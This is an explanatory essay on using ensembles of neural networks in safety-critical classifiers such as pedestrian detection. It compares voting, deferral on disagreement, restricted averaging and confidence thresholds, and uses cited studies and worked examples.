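Improving one member of an ensemble can make the ensemble worse. Suppose three networks classify 100 pictures as pedestrian or clear road, and each is wrong on a different 10. A majority vote is right on all 100. The maker then replaces the third network with one that is wrong on only 6 pictures, but the first network is also wrong on those 6. The vote is now wrong on all 6. A test of the new network alone would show only an improvement, so the maker has to retest the ensemble after every replacement.

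The retest should count negative flips relative to the ensemble already in use. Suppose that on 30,000 pictures, the new ensemble corrects 60 of the old one's errors and makes 40 new ones. If the two ensembles were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

Someone should also look at all 40 new errors. Forty confusions between cyclists and pedestrians may not matter, but one missed pedestrian in clear daylight could be a reason to reject the update. Other parts of the car may depend on what the old ensemble got right. If engineers adjusted the brakes using its outputs, a new error can cause trouble that the old errors didn't.

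### Deferring when the networks disagree

Some redundant systems switch to a backup or a safe default when their programs disagree, instead of voting. Knight and Leveson report that two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs near Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if the results differed.

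An ensemble can do the same by returning no label, or deferring, whenever its networks disagree. Plain averaging keeps any label that all the networks agree on, so this rule catches every novel error and every negative flip. The only errors left are common errors in which every network gives the same wrong label.

Errors shared by every member of an ensemble can be frequent. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested groups of three language models on written radiology questions. All three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions without extra material, and on 6.5% when they could use retrieved articles. A disagreement check would have accepted all of these answers. The rate for image classifiers will differ, but a maker can measure it from saved outputs.

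The check also rejects many pictures that the ensemble would have labelled correctly. *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, by Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, gives an example of seven networks trained on road-sign pictures, half of which had wrong labels. Three networks recognised a 70 km/h sign, while the other four each gave a different wrong answer. A system that requires a majority would alert the driver, although a plurality vote would have returned the right label.

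A car can avoid some needless deferrals by comparing the actions that its networks' labels require instead of the labels themselves. If one network labels an object a cyclist and another labels it a pedestrian, the car should brake either way, so it can brake without deciding which label is right. It needs to defer only when the labels require different actions.

### Restricting the average

Another safeguard is to average the probabilities as usual, but pick the final label only from those that at least one network ranked first. This method always gives an answer, which in the earlier road example is "cyclist" instead of "clear road".

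This rule returns only labels that at least one network chose. Like any such rule, it makes no new errors, but it can't be right when every network is wrong. When all the networks agree, the ensemble gives the same label, and if every network passes a safe-set test, the ensemble passes too. Unlike adding up the road-user probabilities, this rule never makes the car brake when every network classifies the road as clear.

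However, the restricted average can change abruptly. If a slight change in network 2's output in the road example puts "clear road" just ahead of "pedestrian", "clear road" becomes a permitted label and the ensemble predicts it. Negative flips also remain possible, because a wrong label that one network chose can still have the highest average.

A more limited form of deferral returns no answer only when the plain average selects a label that no network chose. The table compares these options on the 10,000 invented pictures used earlier to count errors. It also assumes that the three networks give the same wrong label on 180 of the 300 common errors, and that the restricted average corrects 9 of the 16 novel errors where at least one network was right.

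| Safeguard | Right | Wrong | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,445 | 555 | 0 |
| Restricted average | 9,449 | 551 | 0 |
| Defer if no network chose the winning label | 9,440 | 534 | 26 |
| Defer if the networks disagree | 8,900 | 180 | 920 |

Deferring on every disagreement removes 375 wrong answers but also 545 right ones. The narrower check removes 21 wrong answers and only 5 right ones, but leaves most of the errors. A maker has to test on its own images whether the restricted average or the narrower check is worth using.

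### Measured trade-offs between wrong and rejected answers

A study of German road signs shows how much a system can gain by rejecting pictures it is uncertain about. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues arranged three small networks in sequence. Before each one, another network judged whether that network was likely to be right and, if not, passed the picture on. If none of the three was judged suitable, the system gave no answer.

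| | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three networks with rejection | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Three networks, always answering | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

The system rejected 3,533 images, of which the last network would have classified only 412 correctly. But these networks were far less accurate than is usual for this benchmark, and a more accurate network leaves fewer errors to reject. Because the system learned when to reject images, its results don't show how well a simple check for disagreement between networks would work.

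In *Herds of Dumb Models*, Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández tested a system that answered only when all its groups of networks agreed. They divided 128 weak networks into eight groups and tested them on 300 CIFAR-10 pictures. On average, a single group gave 175.5 right answers and 3 wrong ones. When all eight groups had to agree, the system gave 134 right answers and no wrong ones, so it lost about 41 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones. The paper lists 74 pictures as "I don't know" and doesn't account for the other 92, on which the groups presumably disagreed.

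The system made no errors in 134 accepted answers, but the true error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as 2.2% at 95% confidence. The researchers also showed the system 300 pictures from CIFAR-100, whose official categories the networks had never learned. All eight groups agreed on a label for 15 of the pictures. The researchers inspected these and judged only 4 to be real mistakes, because the other 11 showed things, such as vehicles, that fit a label the networks knew.

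A maker can't rely on disagreement between classifiers alone to reveal that a picture is unlike the training data. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, compared several ways to reject doubtful answers, including confidence thresholds, checks on the input and voting. Voting left the fewest wrong answers overall. But when the researchers rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered the pictures, voting rejected 90% of the altered pictures in a collection of faces, 37% in one of flowers and 25% in one of food. Some of the answers it accepted may have been right, since rotating a picture of a flower doesn't change what it shows.

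Any comparison should include a single network with a confidence threshold, which needs fewer resources than an ensemble. In the same study, one network that rejected answers below 80% confidence was right on 62.2% of pictures, wrong on 5.1% and gave no answer on 32.7%. On the flower pictures, only about 30% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

### The case for deploying an ensemble

An ensemble can be the safer choice even though it makes errors that a single network would not. Suppose a single network misses 100 pedestrians in a million, and an ensemble misses 60, including 10 whom the single network would have detected. The ensemble endangers those 10 people and protects 50 others. Nobody can know beforehand who the 10 will be, so the change lowers the risk for pedestrians in general. This argument fails if the new errors mainly affect one group, such as wheelchair users, which is a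 reason to examine the errors as well as count them.

Redundancy also lets the car use disagreement between networks as a warning, which a single network can't provide. When networks label the same picture differently, at least one must be wrong, and the car can detect the disagreement without knowing the right label. Confidence thresholds also give a warning, but they may miss a picture that one network gets wrong and another gets right, both with high confidence.

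The strongest objection is that five networks need about five times the computation of one. If each takes 20 milliseconds and they run one after another, the answer arrives 80 milliseconds later than a single network's would, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels another 1.6 metres in that time. Running them in parallel avoids the delay but needs more hardware, and Knight and Leveson note that extra components can make a system less reliable overall.

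The right comparison for an ensemble is therefore the best single network that the same hardware could run, with its own threshold for rejecting doubtful answers. A maker can test both on the same pictures, counting dangerous errors and needless stops after each system's fallback has acted. If the single network does as well, the ensemble's extra parts aren't worth adding.
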